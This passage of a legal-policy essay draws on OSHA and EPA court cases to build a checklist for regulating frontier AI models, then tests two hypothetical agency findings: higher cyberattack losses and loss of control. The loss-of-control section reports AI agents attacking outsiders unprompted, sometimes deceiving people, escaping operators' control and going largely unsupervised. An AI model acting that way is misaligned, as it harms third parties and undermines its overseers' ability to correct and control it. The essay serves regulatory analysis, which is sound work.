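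*Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* (1986) is closer to what an AI regulator would need. OSHA had cut the limit for ethylene oxide, a sterilizing gas, from 50 ppm to 1 ppm. It estimated 63 to 109 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers at the old limit and about 1 to 2 at the new one. Industry attacked the human and animal studies separately and found real faults in them. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit because the evidence as a whole supported it. But the court sent back OSHA's decision not to add a limit on short exposures, because the record didn't support the agency's reasons.

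In 1989, OSHA tried to save time by setting exposure limits for 428 substances in a single rule, which lowered 212 limits, added 164 and left 52 unchanged. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit accepted that one rule can cover many substances but required OSHA to support each limit separately with sufficient evidence. For many of the substances, OSHA had described the health effects without showing how large the risk was at existing exposures. The court threw out the entire rule, including the limits that industry hadn't challenged.

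An agency can also lose in court for being more cautious than its own evidence supports. EPA concluded in 1998 that chloroform in drinking water probably causes cancer only above a certain dose, but it kept its goal for chloroform at zero, the default for carcinogens, while it waited for further advice from its scientists. In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set the goal aside because the law required EPA to use the best science available at the time, even if it might change its conclusion later.

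These decisions partly settle Powell's question in *Benzene* of whether an agency always needs a number. The Eleventh Circuit asked OSHA to quantify *or explain* the risk to a reasonable degree, and the Fifth Circuit asked for the likelihood of harm in general terms. So courts don't always require a precise figure, but an agency that doesn't address how likely the harm is will probably lose in either court.

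### A checklist from the cases

Before it restricts a class of models, an agency should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Does the statute cover this kind of harm, and has the agency followed the right procedure? (*NFIB*, *Gulf South*)
2. Does the record say how likely the harm is, at least roughly? (*Gulf South*, *AFL-CIO*)
3. Do the data describe the models, users and conditions that the finding is about? (*Gulf South*)
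4. Do several kinds of evidence support the finding, so that it can survive a fault in one of them? (*Tyson*)
5. Does the finding hold for every model in the class? (*AFL-CIO*)
6. Has the agency dropped any default that its own evidence contradicts? (*Chlorine Chemistry*)
7. Does the record explain the uncertainty and the reason for each assumption? (*Baltimore Gas*)
8. Would the rule reduce the risk? (*Benzene*)

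Two invented findings show how the checklist works. Suppose Congress has passed a law modeled on OSHA's that lets an agency restrict a class of frontier models if substantial evidence shows that the class poses a significant risk. The agency chooses the class proposed earlier, models that can cheaply take over a network like AISI's Zero Energy.

### First finding: higher losses from cyberattacks

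*Models in this class significantly raise the losses that American organizations suffer from cyberattacks.*

The agency's evidence is strongest on capability. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in every run, and models from two developers have broken into real organizations. The models also form a coherent class because every one of them has passed the same test, whereas OSHA's 428 substances harmed people in many different ways.

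The agency's evidence would be weak on the step from break-ins to losses. Its main dollar figures would come from SaferAI's ransomware model, in which a stronger AI roughly doubles the most likely annual loss. A challenger would point out that the uncertainty in each loss figure is far larger than the difference between the figures. She would also point out that the simulated experts who supplied these figures were all the same Anthropic model, so the agency would be relying on the product of a company it regulates.

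*Benzene* required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. If SaferAI's ranges for the weaker and the stronger AI are independent and the losses are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that losses are higher with the stronger AI is roughly two in three. The real chance is probably greater, because the largest uncertainties, such as the number of gangs, move both estimates in the same direction. But the agency also has to show that the increase is large enough to be significant, which this calculation doesn't do. It should decide in advance how large an increase counts as significant, have human experts estimate the increase directly, and report how often the simulated increase exceeds that threshold.

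Challengers would also compare Zero Energy with the complaint homes, because the test conditions favored the models. The agency's best answer would be to claim only that these models make a successful attack substantially more likely, support this with tests on defended networks with the safeguards on, and use the dollar estimates only to show the rough scale of the losses. Crime data would help more than another expert panel. If attacks per organization rose after models in the class became available, and rose most where attackers had used AI, the agency would have something like epidemiological evidence.

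The last problem is whether a rule for closed models would work if attackers can switch to open-weight ones. The agency could answer that defenders have time to fix flaws before open-weight models catch up, but it would need evidence that they use that time. With that evidence and a modest claim, the finding would have a good chance of being upheld in the D.C. Circuit. The Fifth Circuit could still reject it because of the dollar estimates if the agency made them central.

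### Second finding: loss of control

*Models in this class pose a significant risk of loss of control.*

This finding could be easy or nearly impossible to support, depending on how "loss of control" is defined. The U.S. Senate's bill includes any case in which a system deviates from its operators' rules or "operates beyond the scope intended" by them. By that definition, models have already escaped control many times, and a court would readily accept that they will again. But the definition also covers an agent that edits the wrong spreadsheet, so a challenger would argue that nobody can call the risk significant without separating the harmless cases from the dangerous ones.

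If loss of control means a catastrophe that people can't reverse, the agency has strong evidence for the first steps of the assessment and almost none for the last. It can show that agents attack outsiders without being asked to and sometimes deceive people to do it. It could also call witnesses to testify about supervision. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents now do so much, so fast, that people often can't supervise them in detail and companies rely on other AI systems to do it. But no one has a defensible estimate of how often an undetected harmful action leads to catastrophe, so a court couldn't tell from the record whether the risk is large or tiny.

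The agency would probably rely on Powell, who thought that expert testimony could be enough if substantial evidence showed that no reasonable estimate was possible. It could easily show that no such estimate is possible. A challenger would reply that the agency then can't know that the risk is significant either, and could quote *Gulf South* on the need to predict likelihood. The challenger would also cite Anthropic's "very low" rating of its own model and Trump's dismissal of the danger. The judges in *Gulf South* called it "disconcerting" that EPA, FDA and OSHA were less worried about formaldehyde than the Commission was, though they didn't rely on that disagreement.

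Defining the class by capability is also a problem here, because models that can take over Zero Energy may differ widely in how often they attack without being asked to. Under *AFL-CIO*, the agency would need to test each of these models or define the class by behavior instead.
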